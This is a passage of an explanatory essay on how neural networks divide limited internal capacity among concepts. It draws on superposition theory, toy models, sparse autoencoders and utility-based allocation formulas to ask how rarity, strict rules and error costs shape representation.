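# How Rarity, Strict Rules and the Cost of Errors Shape the Internal Machinery a Model Devotes to a Concept

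## What the question asks and how internal machinery is counted

Capacity allocation is how a neural network's limited internal space is divided among the things it represents. By learning to predict the next piece of text, a language model learns a very large number of distinctions, such as those between French and English, verbs and nouns, and working and broken programs. It has far fewer internal dimensions than distinctions, so some concepts get more space than others. The difference might depend on how rare a concept is, how strict the rules in its domain are, or how serious it is to get the concept wrong.

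A person who types "turn rihgt" in a chat message about walking directions will still be understood, but a programmer who types "rihgt" for the variable "right" gets an error. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) found a component inside Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the misspelling in the program but not to the one in the message. This observation is not enough to conclude that models have more machinery for noticing errors where errors matter, because it doesn't explain why the component is there, and one component is a poor measure of how much machinery there is in total.

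### Activations, features and shared dimensions

A neural network alternates weighted sums with simple nonlinear functions. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, define a neuron as one output of such a weighted sum, and its activation as its value for a given input. A layer with 1,000 neurons therefore turns each input into a list of 1,000 numbers, or a point in 1,000-dimensional space.

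*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) uses "feature" for a property of the input that the network represents, usually as a direction in its activation space. Most later work has adopted the paper's vocabulary. If "is written in French" is a feature represented this way, French text moves the activations along that direction. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that a satisfactory definition of a feature is hard to find, and they work with several.

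A space of 1,000 dimensions has room for only 1,000 mutually perpendicular directions. A network can represent more features than that by letting their directions overlap, which is called superposition. The overlap causes interference, meaning that a reading of one feature also includes a little of every other feature whose direction overlaps with it.

The smallest case has two features and one dimension. Suppose that a mention of chess sets the single activation to +1 and a mention of Wales sets it to −1. A positive number then means chess, a negative number means Wales, and zero means neither. The scheme fails only when a text mentions both, because the two values cancel and the reading is "neither". *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the field by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), calculates the expected squared error when each feature occurs independently with probability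 p. Giving the whole dimension to chess and ignoring Wales produces an error of p. Sharing the dimension produces an error of 2p², because both readings are wrong when the features coincide. At p = 1 per cent, sharing gives an error of 0.0002, fifty times smaller than the 0.01 from ignoring Wales. Sharing gives the larger error when p is above 1/2.

The trick depends on a nonlinear cut-off that discards values of the wrong sign. With this cut-off, the reading accounts for about 99 per cent of each feature's variance at p = 1 per cent, while the best purely linear reading accounts for half, however rare the features are.

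Ivanitskiy and colleagues illustrate how three features can fit in two dimensions by drawing red, green and blue as arrows 120 degrees apart in a plane. Any mixture of at most two colours has its own point in the plane. If all three can be present, different mixtures can share a point, as a dark red and a medium salmon do. Whether overlap makes colours indistinguishable therefore depends on which features occur together.

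### Rarity, strictness and two kinds of cost

One candidate cause is rarity, meaning how seldom a concept or task occurs in the training data. Rarity is not the same as difficulty, and Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) vary frequency and complexity separately in *Why Larger Models Learn More*. They rank features by utility, which in their model is a task's frequency times the variance the feature explains within that task.

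Strictness is how little an output can vary and still be right. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) formally defines a programming language as the set of strings that satisfy its syntactic and semantic rules. Any other string is invalid, whereas prose has no such sharp boundary. *Code Is More Than Text* (2026) uses the term "token fragility" for the practical result (a token is a word or word fragment that a model reads and writes as one unit). One flipped operator or misspelt function name can break a whole program, while a reader can usually recover from a wrong word in a sentence.

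A single file can contain both strict and lenient text, because programmers write comments in ordinary language. *Code Is More Than Text* tests whether a model's uncertainty about its own tokens separates working programs from faulty ones. Uncertainty at the code tokens scored 0.716 and uncertainty at the comment tokens scored 0.375, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. These scores show where in the file a program's correctness is at stake, but they describe the model's outputs, and a model could show this pattern with or without extra internal machinery for code.

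The cost of an error can mean either its penalty in the training objective or the harm it does after deployment. In the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, the training penalty depends on "importance", a number that multiplies the squared error on a feature, so the experimenter can make one feature matter ten times as much as another. Ordinary language-model training has no term for harm after deployment. The usual loss for a token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct one, so a model that gives the right digit a probability of 0.01 incurs a loss of about 4.6 whether the digit belongs to a drug dose or a football score. Real-world harm can affect training only if someone converts it into something that training responds to, such as more examples of drug doses, a heavier weight on those tokens, or a reward that depends on getting them right.

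These factors are hard to separate in code. Code has strict rules, but it is also common in training data, and its brackets and indentation make it look different from other text. *Show Me Your Code! Kill Code Poisoning* (2025), drawing on earlier work by Hindle and colleagues, also describes the code people write as simple and highly repetitive. A model could have many code features because of any of these properties.

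Strict rules may also shape a model's machinery through the ordinary training loss, even if no one attached a special penalty to errors in code. In a log of a programming session, a misspelt variable makes an error message likely on the next line, while in a chat the reply carries on as though the word were correct. Detecting the misspelling therefore improves next-token prediction a good deal in the log but hardly at all in the chat. If this explains the component in Claude 3 Sonnet, the component did not form because broken programs are a nuisance to people. Telling the explanations apart requires experiments that change frequency, strictness and penalty one at a time.

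### Ways of measuring machinery

"How much machinery does the model have for this concept?" can mean at least five things:

1. Does the network represent the concept at all?
2. How much of a dimension does the concept have to itself?
3. How many units respond to it, whether neurons, experts or the directions that an analysis tool finds?
4. How many dimensions does it occupy?
5. How much stops working when someone removes parts?

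The fraction of a dimension that a feature has to itself is its capacity. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, define it for a feature i with direction w_i as

C_i = |w_i|⁴ / Σ_j (w_i · w_j)²

The sum runs over all features, including i. The numerator measures how strongly the network represents the feature, and the denominator adds its overlap with every other feature. A feature perpendicular to all others has a capacity of 1, and Scherlis and colleagues assign a capacity of 0 to a feature that the network does not embed.

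For chess and Wales, w₁ = 1 and w₂ = −1, so each has capacity 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. Doubling the length of the chess direction, to w₁ = 2, raises the capacity of chess to 16/(16 + 4) = 0.8 and lowers that of Wales to 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2. The three colours each have capacity 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3. The capacities add up to 1 in the one-dimensional cases and to 2 in the two-dimensional colour case. Their sum can never exceed the number of dimensions, so once the sum reaches that limit, one concept can gain capacity only if others lose it.

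Shi and colleagues count seven quantities that appear in discussions of capacity, including the number of messages a layer can distinguish at a given numerical precision and the width needed to read several active features at once. The formula above describes only the geometry of directions, so a feature can have high capacity and no effect on what the model does. The formula also requires every feature's direction. Experimenters have this information for toy models but not for large language models, which they have to study with indirect tools.

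A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to test whether they can read some property from them, such as whether a text is in French. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but it is weak evidence that the model uses it, because even a network with random weights passes along a good deal of information. In a chess experiment that Shi and colleagues describe, probes on an untrained network scored 0.89 at telling whether castling was still allowed, probably because castling rights correlate with the move number. A probe can also fail when the information is present. A linear probe on the chess-and-Wales dimension would do badly even though both features are there.

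Probes require a named property, whereas a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is used to look for directions without one. An SAE is a small second network that rewrites each activation vector as a weighted sum of directions, called latents, from a long learned list, under a penalty that keeps most of the weights at zero. Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. Fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and together they accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations. Templeton and colleagues call the latents features, but "latent" is the more cautious term because a latent may not match anything the model uses, and an SAE can split one feature among several latents.

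Mixture-of-experts models have larger units to count, called experts, which are parallel sub-networks within a layer. Each mixture-of-experts layer has many experts, and a small routing function sends each token to only a few of them. Researchers can record which experts process code and which process poetry. Elhage and colleagues predicted that these models would show less superposition, because keeping a neuron separate takes little computation if it runs only when needed. Shi and colleagues found no direct test of this prediction.

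Finally, ablation means removing a component, or setting it to zero or a neutral value, and seeing what the model can no longer do. It is the only one of these tools that directly tests whether the model uses the component. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on a six-level scale, with a successful probe near the bottom and an intervention that changes behaviour in the expected way near the top. The choice of neutral value affects the result, so ablation studies that use different values are hard to compare.

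### Where the measures disagree

Counting the units that respond to a concept is the most natural approach and probably the least reliable. Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, looked for neurons that are more active on misspelt text than on clean text, then zeroed the top 0.5 per cent. They tested whether the model could still name a word from its definition, such as "a young swan". In the 2-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2, accuracy fell from 0.86 to 0.73 on misspelt definitions and from 1.00 to 0.84 on clean ones. Zeroing as many random neurons left accuracy on clean definitions at 0.98, so these "typo neurons" evidently do much besides handling typos. In the 27-billion-parameter version, zeroing the typo neurons lowered accuracy by only 0.04 on either kind of text.

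The same experiment weakens the contrast between the program and the chat message. Models contain neurons that respond to misspellings in prose and help to correct them, so one latent's failure to activate on "turn rihgt" is no evidence that the model lacks machinery for ordinary typos.

The number of latents can be an even more misleading measure of how much a direction matters to a model's output. Shi and colleagues describe a case from Braun and colleagues (2024) in which a standard SAE placed 593 latents around a single direction in a model's activations, while a variant also trained to preserve the model's output placed only two there. The activations varied a great deal along this direction, and standard SAE training rewards capturing such variation, but ablating the direction after the first token barely changed what the model wrote.

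Neuron counts can also mislead when two features lie along perpendicular directions that both run diagonally to the neurons. Each neuron then responds to both features, which looks like sharing, even though each feature has a capacity of 1 and the two don't interfere. Capacity, however, doesn't measure how many dimensions a concept uses. A single direction has a capacity of at most 1, but some concepts need more than one direction. Shi and colleagues cite evidence that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which takes two dimensions.

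More machinery also doesn't necessarily make a behaviour more robust. Ten components make it harder to destroy than one would if they can replace one another, but easier if all ten must work in sequence. In an example from Gurnee and colleagues (2023), also in the survey, ablating one neuron that detects French text raised the loss by 8 per cent in a model with 70 million parameters and by 0.2 per cent in one with 6.9 billion. The larger model may carry the distinction in many places that can replace one another, though the small effect could also mean that the neuron never did much. A dedicated dimension protects a feature from interference, but it also lets anyone who finds that direction erase the feature without disturbing its neighbours.

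Sharing can also make a model vulnerable to attack, because a small, deliberately chosen change to the input can activate many overlapping features whose interference adds up in one reading. In the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, vulnerability to such attacks more than tripled as superposition formed. Stevinson and colleagues (2026) gave a small network as many dimensions as classes, and all 1,000 attempted attacks failed. The evidence for large networks is mixed. One estimate, based on SAE latents, found that training against attacks can increase the number of features in use as robustness improves.

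## What theory predicts when capacity is limited

A layer has a fixed number of dimensions, so giving more capacity to one concept leaves less for others. Suppose that moving a hundredth of a dimension from chess to Wales would raise the loss on chess by 0.001 and lower the loss on Wales by 0.003. The move would lower the total loss by 0.002, so the network has not reached its minimum loss. At the minimum, no such move remains. A loss-minimising network therefore uses each unit of capacity where it reduces the total loss most. How much capacity goes to a concept that is rare, has strict rules or carries a high penalty for errors depends on how much loss each unit removes there.

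### Equal marginal benefit

Scherlis and colleagues write this as a minimisation of the loss over the capacities C_i, whose sum can't exceed the number of dimensions. The marginal benefit of a feature is the loss that a little more capacity would remove, −∂L/∂C_i. At the minimum, a single threshold t applies to the whole layer:

- A feature with part of a dimension has a marginal benefit of exactly t.
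- A feature with a whole dimension has a marginal benefit of t or more.
- An ignored feature has a marginal benefit of t or less, even for its first sliver of capacity.

The derivation assumes that extra capacity never raises the loss and that every allocation within the budget can be achieved by some arrangement of directions. Scherlis and colleagues prove the second assumption for their own definition of capacity, but the rule holds for any definition that satisfies both assumptions.

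Whether features share a dimension depends on how the benefit of extra capacity changes as a feature gets more of it. Suppose two equally valuable features compete for one dimension, and giving either feature the whole dimension removes 100 units of loss. With diminishing returns, half a dimension might remove 70, so splitting it removes 140 in total and the features share. With rising returns, half a dimension might remove only 30, so splitting it removes 60 and it is better to give everything to one feature. With constant returns, half a dimension removes 50 and the split makes no difference, but if one feature is even slightly more valuable, it gets the whole dimension.

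Scherlis and colleagues solve one small network exactly to see when each case arises. The network has to compute a weighted sum of the squares of its input features, with coefficient v_i on feature i, and it has fewer neurons than features. From their equations, the marginal benefit of capacity is

2 [(k − 1) v_i / ((k − 3) C_i + 2)]²

Here k is the kurtosis of the features, which is large when a variable is usually zero and occasionally far from it. If a feature is active with probability p and its active values are spread evenly around zero, k = 9/(5p). When k is above 3, the denominator grows with C_i and returns diminish, whereas returns rise when k is below 3. For this kind of feature, k is above 3 when p is below 0.6.

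Suppose two such features compete for one dimension, and one has a coefficient three times the other's. If each is active at least 60 per cent of the time, the feature with the larger coefficient takes the whole dimension. If each is active 10 per cent of the time, that feature gets 0.82 of the dimension and the other gets 0.18. The larger coefficient would then have to be 8.5 times the smaller for its feature to take the whole dimension, and at 1 per cent it would have to be about 90 times the smaller. Rare features are seldom active at the same time, so sharing a dimension works almost as well for them as having one each.

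In this model, sharing capacity does less harm when features are rare. The model does not show whether a rare feature gets less capacity than a common one, because Scherlis and colleagues give all features the same kurtosis and variance. With equal variance, a feature that is active in 1 per cent of inputs takes values about ten times as large as one that is always active, which makes up for its rarity.

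### Frequency times variance

In Huang and colleagues' model, tasks differ in frequency, and task k makes up a fraction π_k of the training data. Its correct output depends on several directions in the input, with the j-th direction contributing variance λ_kj. A task is complex in their sense if these variances fall slowly with j, because predicting its output then takes many directions. The network maps every input to N shared dimensions and uses a separate linear readout for each task.

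The optimal allocation follows in three steps. For any choice of N dimensions, the best readout recovers the part of a task's output that lies inside them, so the task's error is the variance left outside. Weighting each error by the task's frequency and adding them up gives the total loss. A standard result about eigenvalues, Ky Fan's maximum principle, then identifies the N dimensions that leave the least outside. If different tasks use perpendicular directions, each direction has a utility of

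u_kj = π_k λ_kj

and the best network keeps the N directions with the largest utilities.

Consider three tasks with frequencies of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. In each task, the directions have variances of 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. Their utilities are:

| Task | First direction | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common (0.7) | 0.700 | 0.175 | 0.078 | 0.044 |
| Middle (0.2) | 0.200 | 0.050 | 0.022 | 0.013 |
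| Rare (0.1) | 0.100 | 0.025 | 0.011 | 0.006 |
| Rare, with ten times the loss weight | 1.000 | 0.250 | 0.111 | 0.063 |

A network of width 4 keeps the four directions with the largest utilities, which are 0.700, 0.200, 0.175 and 0.100. The common task gets two directions and the other tasks get one each. If the experimenter multiplies the rare task's loss by ten, the four largest utilities become 1.000, 0.700, 0.250 and 0.200, so the rare task gets two directions and the others get one each. The common task's error then rises from 0.39 to 0.64, and the rare task's falls from 0.64 to 0.39. The average error over the data, calculated without the extra weight, rises from 0.47 to 0.62.

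The loss weight and the frequency both multiply the task's error in the formula, so giving the rare task ten times the weight has the same optimum as adding examples until it makes up 53 per cent of the data. A researcher who found two directions for this task in a trained network could not tell from the count whether the task had been common or its errors had been heavily weighted.

Rarity on its own only lowers utility. Halving a task's frequency halves the utility of each of its directions. In the unweighted example, a network needs a width of 3 to keep the common task's second direction and a width of 9 to keep the rare task's. A task that is both rare and complex does worst, because its later directions carry much of its output but have low utilities.

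The formula also has no term for harm after deployment, so such harm can change the allocation only through extra examples or a higher loss weight.

Directions in this model don't share dimensions the way chess and Wales did. Suppose one of the network's dimensions points along a common direction with utility μ, and training turns it by an angle θ towards a rare direction with utility u. The loss changes by (μ − u) sin²θ. If u is smaller than μ, any turn raises the loss, and if u is larger, a quarter turn lowers it most. The returns are constant because the readout is linear.

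### What changes when features can overlap

A nonlinear cut-off lets a network keep more features than it has dimensions, so the linear model overestimates how many rare concepts a network must drop. In *Emergent phases of superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) work out the theory for Elhage and colleagues' toy model when it has thousands of features, all weighted equally in the loss.

The analysis begins with features that all have the same frequency p. Leaving a feature out produces an error roughly proportional to p, whatever the width of the layer. Representing it produces an error from crosstalk with other features active at the same time. With n features, of which E are active on an average input, and a layer of width m, the crosstalk error is roughly proportional to p × (E/m) × log(n/E). Since both errors scale with p, it doesn't affect which is larger, and representing every feature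 becomes worthwhile once m exceeds a critical width of about E log(n/E). With 10,000 features and 50 active at a time, that is about 265 dimensions, up to a constant factor, while a layer without overlap would need 10,000. Below the critical width, the layer represents some features and leaves out the rest, even though they are all statistically identical.

When frequencies differ, features enter the represented group in order of frequency, and the critical width rises. Among represented features, the more frequent ones occupy more of a dimension and have less crosstalk. Guo and colleagues found the same trends in trained toy networks, though their account of unequal frequencies holds only when the differences are moderate. A rare concept may therefore not be represented at all in a narrow layer, while in a wide layer it is represented with less protection from interference.

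When features overlap, giving errors about a feature more weight is also no longer exactly equivalent to making the feature more frequent. Greater frequency makes the feature collide with its neighbours more often, while greater weight only raises the penalty for each collision. Suppose that chess and Wales each appear in 6 per cent of texts, independently, and that only one dimension is available for both. If errors about chess count tenfold, sharing the dimension gives a weighted error of 11 × 0.06 × 0.06, or about 0.04, which is still better than the 0.06 from ignoring Wales. If chess instead becomes ten times as frequent, sharing gives 2 × 0.6 × 0.06 = 0.072, which is worse than 0.06, so chess gets the whole dimension.

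### Why allocation can jump from nothing to everything

The capacity a model gives to a concept need not change in step with the concept's frequency. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) consider a model trained on a mixture of web text and a smaller set of facts, such as people's birth dates. They measure capacity as the number of bits of information the trained model holds about the data, and compare the optimal model to someone packing a knapsack who starts with the items worth most per unit of weight.

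The facts make up a fraction r of the mixture, and within that fraction each fact occurs with the same frequency p, so every bit stored about the facts reduces the loss by the same amount, rp. For web text, the first bits stored capture patterns that help almost everywhere, and later bits help less and less. Gu and colleagues assume that the loss on web text falls as a power of capacity, in line with measured scaling laws.

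The best model therefore uses all its capacity for web text until a bit about the facts would reduce loss more than another bit about web text. It then uses any additional capacity for the facts until it has stored them all. If the switch comes at 1,000 units of capacity and the facts take up 100, a model with 1,000 units stores none of the facts and a model with 1,100 stores all of them. A small change in how often the facts appear can have the same effect. With the exponent that Gu and colleagues fitted to their web data, the larger model goes from storing all the facts to storing none when they become about 12 per cent rarer.

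The threshold frequency falls as models grow. If the loss on web text falls as M^(−α), where M is capacity, the threshold is proportional to 1/M^(α+1). The fitted α was about 0.28, so doubling the capacity lowers the threshold by a factor of about 2.4. The argument also implies that a model can learn more facts from a training set that contains fewer of them. If equally frequent facts fill a fixed share of the data, removing half of them doubles the frequency of the rest, which can lift them over the threshold.

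The abrupt jump depends on the facts being equally frequent. In a collection like Wikipedia, where frequencies vary, different facts would cross their thresholds at different model sizes, so the total number stored could rise smoothly even though each fact still went abruptly from absent to stored. If a small model lacks a rare concept, that is therefore only weak evidence that a slightly larger model lacks it too.

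### How much a higher cost buys

In the model of Huang and colleagues, the number of directions a task gains from a higher loss weight depends on how fast its variances fall. If the j-th variance is 1/j² and the layer is wide enough that the cut-off barely changes, multiplying the weight by ten multiplies the number of directions by √10, or about 3.2. If each variance is half the previous one, the same increase adds only about 3.3 directions, however many the task had before. A concept that needs only one direction gains no more once it has that direction.

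Rate-distortion theory is the part of information theory that deals with lossy compression. It shows that describing a Gaussian quantity with variance ν to within a mean squared error d takes at least ½ log₂(ν/d) bits. Lecture notes from Linköping University show that the best way to divide bits among several independent quantities of this kind is to set one error level for all of them and give no bits to any quantity whose variance is already below that level. The optimum therefore has a common threshold, as in the work of Scherlis and colleagues. *Rate-Distortion Bounds for Heterogeneous Random Fields on Finite Lattices* (2026) proves that, at the optimum, a further unit of error reduction takes the same number of bits in every part that receives any.

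*Clear-Weighted Bit Allocation for Satellite Downlinks* (2026) adds weights to the errors. Multiplying the weight of one quantity by w divides its best error by w and raises its ideal number of bits by ½ log₂ w. A tenfold weight therefore adds about 1.7 bits, and a hundredfold weight adds about 3.3. These figures apply to a quantity that already receives some bits. A quantity below the cut-off may receive none until its weight is high enough to lift it above the cut-off.

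In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) use a model that connects bits with geometry. They rank features by importance, meaning how much a feature helps reduce loss, taking into account how often it occurs. Each feature has an isolation score s, which compares its contribution to the activity of its best-matching neuron with the contribution of other features. The benefit of isolating a feature is its importance times log(1 + s), so returns diminish as s grows. The total isolation across features can't exceed a budget proportional to the number of neurons.

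At the optimum, 1 + s is proportional to importance down to a cut-off rank, and the isolation s is zero beyond it. If importance is inversely proportional to the square of the rank and the cut-off is at rank 10, the top feature has an isolation of 99, the fifth has 3 and the tenth has none. Above the cut-off, a tenfold rise in importance multiplies 1 + s by ten and adds about 1.7 bits of information about the feature, whatever the starting point, because a Gaussian signal with signal-to-noise ratio s carries ½ log₂(1 + s) bits. Whether a more important concept seems to get much more machinery can therefore depend on whether we measure isolation or information.

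Networks do not have to ration precision the way a compressor does. Shi and colleagues point out that finite width alone does not limit the number of messages a layer can distinguish. A limit in bits requires an assumption about the range and resolution of the activations. For example, a dimension that can take 256 distinguishable values carries at most 8 bits. The logarithmic law is best read as a prediction about how accurately a network represents something, and the utility theorem as a prediction about how many directions it uses.

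### What strict rules should do

None of these theories has a variable for strictness, so it can affect their predictions only by changing how much loss a feature removes each time it is useful or how much capacity the feature needs.

Suppose that a model can predict that the next token in a program is a closing bracket, but not whether it is round, square or curly. If the three are equally likely, its expected loss on that token is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. Tracking which bracket is open reduces the loss to almost zero. In prose, the formality of a text might shift the odds between "large" and "big" from 50:50 to 60:40. Tracking formality then reduces the loss by only 0.03 bits on average, because both words remain likely. The bracket feature reduces the loss about 55 times as much per occurrence, so the formality feature would have to apply about 55 times as often to have the same utility.

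Misreading a strict feature also adds a lot of loss. If interference makes the model give the correct bracket a probability of 0.01, the loss on that token is 6.6 bits. Confusing formal with informal prose adds about 0.12 bits on average. By the rule of equal marginal benefit, a large increase in loss from interference is a reason to give a feature more of a dimension to itself. But tracking a feature reduces loss only where the model can't make the same prediction in some other way. In a familiar phrase such as "len(x)", the nearby characters already predict the closing bracket, so tracking it adds little. A domain can therefore have very strict rules but few occasions where knowing them helps.

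A very useful capability may need little machinery, because one compact rule can cover a whole domain. The mechanism that matches brackets, for example, works in programs the model has never seen, with no extra storage for each one. Facts, by contrast, each need their own storage. In Gu and colleagues' theorem about equally frequent facts, the exactness of a fact does not affect its priority. A year of birth that could be any of 100 equally likely years takes 6.6 bits to store and reduces loss by 6.6 bits each time it comes up. Storing only the decade takes 3.3 bits and reduces loss by 3.3, so each stored bit removes the same amount of loss in both cases.

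Code contains both general rules and arbitrary facts. Its grammar consists largely of general rules, but the names of functions in a software library are arbitrary, much like birth dates. Gu and colleagues illustrate arbitrary knowledge with a world in which popular Python libraries have different functions. On this reasoning, a model should learn strict grammar early and represent it with a few reliable features. If a trained model has a lot of machinery for code, the number of names and conventions it has to store and the amount of code in its training data are more likely causes than the strictness of the grammar.

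This prediction is less secure than the utility theorem, because a rule that is short to write down may still be demanding to compute. Shi and colleagues describe a result by Adler and Shavit (2024) about families of yes-or-no functions. The number of such functions whose answers a layer of width m can represent grows exponentially with m. But a fixed-depth network that must be able to compute every set of functions in the family can handle only about m²/log m of them. Matching deeply nested brackets, or checking that a variable has the right type, may therefore need more width than the rule's length suggests.

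### Before the optimum, and without independence

These formulas describe the best possible network, which training may not reach. Huang and colleagues analyse what happens during training. Common tasks change the network only through the part of their output that it doesn't yet predict, so their updates shrink as the network learns them. In a narrow network that part stays large, and updates from common tasks overwrite what the network has just learned about a rare one.

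They illustrate this with one dimension and two tasks. After an update on the rare task, the dimension points slightly towards it. The next G updates, all on the common task, multiply that alignment by about e^(−2ηG), where η is the learning rate. If η is 0.001, 82 per cent of the alignment survives a gap of 100 updates, but only 14 per cent survives a gap of 1,000. Frequency and loss weight are therefore not interchangeable during training, even in the linear model. An example that appears every 1,000 steps with tenfold weight has about the same average pull as one that appears every 100 steps with normal weight, but the network forgets much more of it between appearances.

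The other main assumption is that tasks are independent. The simple form of the utility theorem requires tasks to use perpendicular directions, and Gu and colleagues assume that the facts and the web text share no information. When tasks share structure, their utilities add up. Suppose the rare and common tasks in the table have the same second direction, as they might if a rare programming language uses the same brackets as a popular one. The shared direction has a utility of 0.175 + 0.025 = 0.2. A network of width 4 keeps it along with the first direction of each task, so the rare task gets two directions without any extra weight or examples. A rare concept built from common parts can therefore be represented much better than you would expect from its frequency alone.

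Correlation can also disadvantage a feature by increasing the error from sharing a dimension. When chess and Wales each appeared in 1 per cent of texts, sharing caused little error because the topics were independent. If half the texts that mention chess also mention Wales, that error rises fiftyfold and equals the error from leaving Wales out, even though neither topic has become more common.

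## Small networks in which frequency and importance are set by hand

To test the formulas for optimal capacity, an experimenter must know a network's features and how frequent and important each one is. Elhage and colleagues therefore trained very small networks on artificial data, where they could choose all three.

### Copying a list through a narrow layer

The input is a list of n numbers, one for each feature. Each number is zero with a probability called the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. If the third number stood for chess, 0 would mean that a text doesn't mention chess and 0.9 that it is mostly about chess. The network has to reproduce the list after squeezing it through a layer with only m dimensions, where m is smaller than n:

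1. It multiplies the input x by a matrix W, which turns n numbers into m. Each column of W is the direction of one feature.
2. It multiplies the result by the transpose of W, which turns the m numbers back into n.
3. It adds a bias to each number.
4. It replaces every negative number with zero. This function is called ReLU.

The whole network is therefore x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b), and its loss is

L = Σ_i I_i (x_i − x′_i)²

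averaged over many inputs. I_i is the importance of feature i. After training, a column of W with a length near 1 belongs to a feature that the network represents, and a column with a length near 0 belongs to one that it ignores.

ReLU sets negative values to zero, which lets two opposed features, such as chess and Wales, share a dimension. When their directions overlap negatively, activating one feature produces a negative false reading of the other, and ReLU removes it. When the overlap is positive but small, a negative bias can cancel the false reading. Without ReLU, the best network with m dimensions keeps the m most important features and drops the rest, however sparse the input is.

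### Five features in two dimensions

Suppose there are five features of decreasing importance and two dimensions. When every feature is active in every input, the two most important features get a dimension each and the network ignores the other three. As the features become sparser, the network packs four of them into two opposed pairs, each with a capacity of 1/2. When they are sparser still, all five directions form a pentagon, and each has a capacity of 2/5. (Elhage and colleagues call this quantity "feature dimensionality", but their formula is the same as the one for capacity.)

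Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart. If one feature has the value 1 and the rest are zero, its two neighbours have raw readings of 0.31 and the two far features have raw readings of −0.81. ReLU removes the negative readings, and a slight negative bias reduces the positive ones. The bias also lowers the active feature's reading, so the network lengthens all five directions to compensate.

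In a network with 20 features and five dimensions, where each feature was 70 per cent as important as the one before, the less important features were the first to share dimensions. The most important features did so only when the input was much sparser.

To isolate the effect of rarity, Elhage and colleagues took five equally important features whose directions formed a pentagon, each active in 5 per cent of inputs, and changed the frequency of just one. The other four directions moved away from it as it became more frequent and gradually closer as it became rarer. Below a certain frequency, the pentagon abruptly collapsed into two opposed pairs, and the network no longer represented the rare feature.

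### How much importance buys a whole dimension

Elhage and colleagues mapped the trade-off between sparsity and importance in networks with two features and one dimension. They gave the first feature an importance of 1 and varied the importance I of the second, "extra" feature from 0.1 to 10. They also varied how often each feature was active, using the same frequency for both, from always to 1 per cent of the time. They trained ten networks for each combination of importance and frequency.

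The network has three natural options, and their losses are easy to work out. If each feature is active with probability p, and the bias fills in the average value of an ignored feature, the losses are:

- I(p/3 − p²/4) for ignoring the extra feature
- p/3 − p²/4 for ignoring the first feature
- (1 + I)p²/6 for sharing the dimension

The variance of a feature is p/3 − p²/4. Both features are active with probability p², and sharing then makes each reading too low by the smaller of the two values.

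Comparing the losses gives the importance at which the extra feature takes the whole dimension:

| Each feature is active in | Importance the extra feature needs |
|---|---|
| 50% of inputs | 1.5 |
| 30% of inputs | 4.2 |
| 10% of inputs | 17.5 |
| 1% of inputs | about 200 |

Weighting a feature's errors tenfold therefore gives it a dedicated dimension if it is active in 30 per cent of inputs, but not if it is active in 10 per cent. The rarer feature can still be represented adequately, because it already has half a dimension, and at that frequency the feature sharing the dimension rarely interferes with it.

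The trained networks showed the same three outcomes as the calculation, with sharp boundaries between them. At a boundary, the extra feature's capacity jumps between 1/2 and 1, or between 1/2 and 0. In the network that Scherlis and colleagues solved, capacity could also take intermediate values such as 0.82 and 0.18. The difference arises partly because the trained networks use the same matrix to write a feature and to read it. A direction of half the normal length therefore reproduces the feature at only a quarter of its strength, which makes partial representation inefficient. Whether capacity increases smoothly or in jumps as a feature is given more weight depends partly on the architecture.

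Jumps also appear in larger versions. With 400 identical features and 30 dimensions, capacities clustered at values such as 3/4, 2/3, 1/2, 2/5 and 3/8, which correspond to regular shapes like the tetrahedron and the pentagon. Elhage and colleagues suspect that this geometry is at least partly peculiar to the toy model.

### When some features are rarer than others

Most of these experiments gave every feature the same sparsity. Jain (2024), in *Effects of Non-Uniform Sparsity on Superposition in Toy Models*, went back to five features in two dimensions and gave them different sparsities. The most important features were the most frequent in one arrangement and the rarest in another. A third arrangement used random sparsities, and a fourth made all the features equally important. Jain trained eight networks for each arrangement, and none of the 32 represented all five features. In a larger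 network with 80 features and 20 dimensions, Jain's measurements imply that about 57 features were represented under uniform sparsity and between 25 and 44 under the uneven arrangements. Differences in average sparsity, rather than unevenness, could explain some of that gap.

In the fourth arrangement, the networks unexpectedly dropped the most frequent features, which seems to contradict the pentagon experiment, where a more frequent feature gained room. Two readers of Jain's post suggested explanations. One was that frequent features take up more room because they collide with their neighbours more often. The other was that the bias can stand in for a feature that is nearly always present.

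The variance formula supports the second suggestion. The error from ignoring a feature rises with its frequency until the feature is active in two thirds of inputs, then falls. Ignoring a feature that is always active adds no more error than ignoring one that is active a third of the time, because the bias already supplies its average value. If Jain's most frequent features were active in most inputs, there was little to gain from representing them. Hardly any concept in language is that common, so the pentagon experiment is probably the better guide to rare concepts.

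Results from the much larger toy networks of Guo and colleagues are consistent with the pentagon result, since these networks represented the most frequent features first. But the narrow networks left out some features even when all were equally frequent, so a concept's absence from a network is, on its own, weak evidence that the concept was rare.

### Weak and strong superposition

*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) showed that a training setting can determine whether a network represents rare features. Liu and colleagues used the same kind of network, with feature frequencies that fell as a power of rank, and varied the weight decay, which shrinks all the weights a little at every step. With strong weight decay, the network represented roughly the most frequent features and ignored the rest, which they call weak superposition. When they reversed the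 weight decay so that it pushed every direction towards a length of 1, the network represented all the features and let them overlap, which is called strong superposition.

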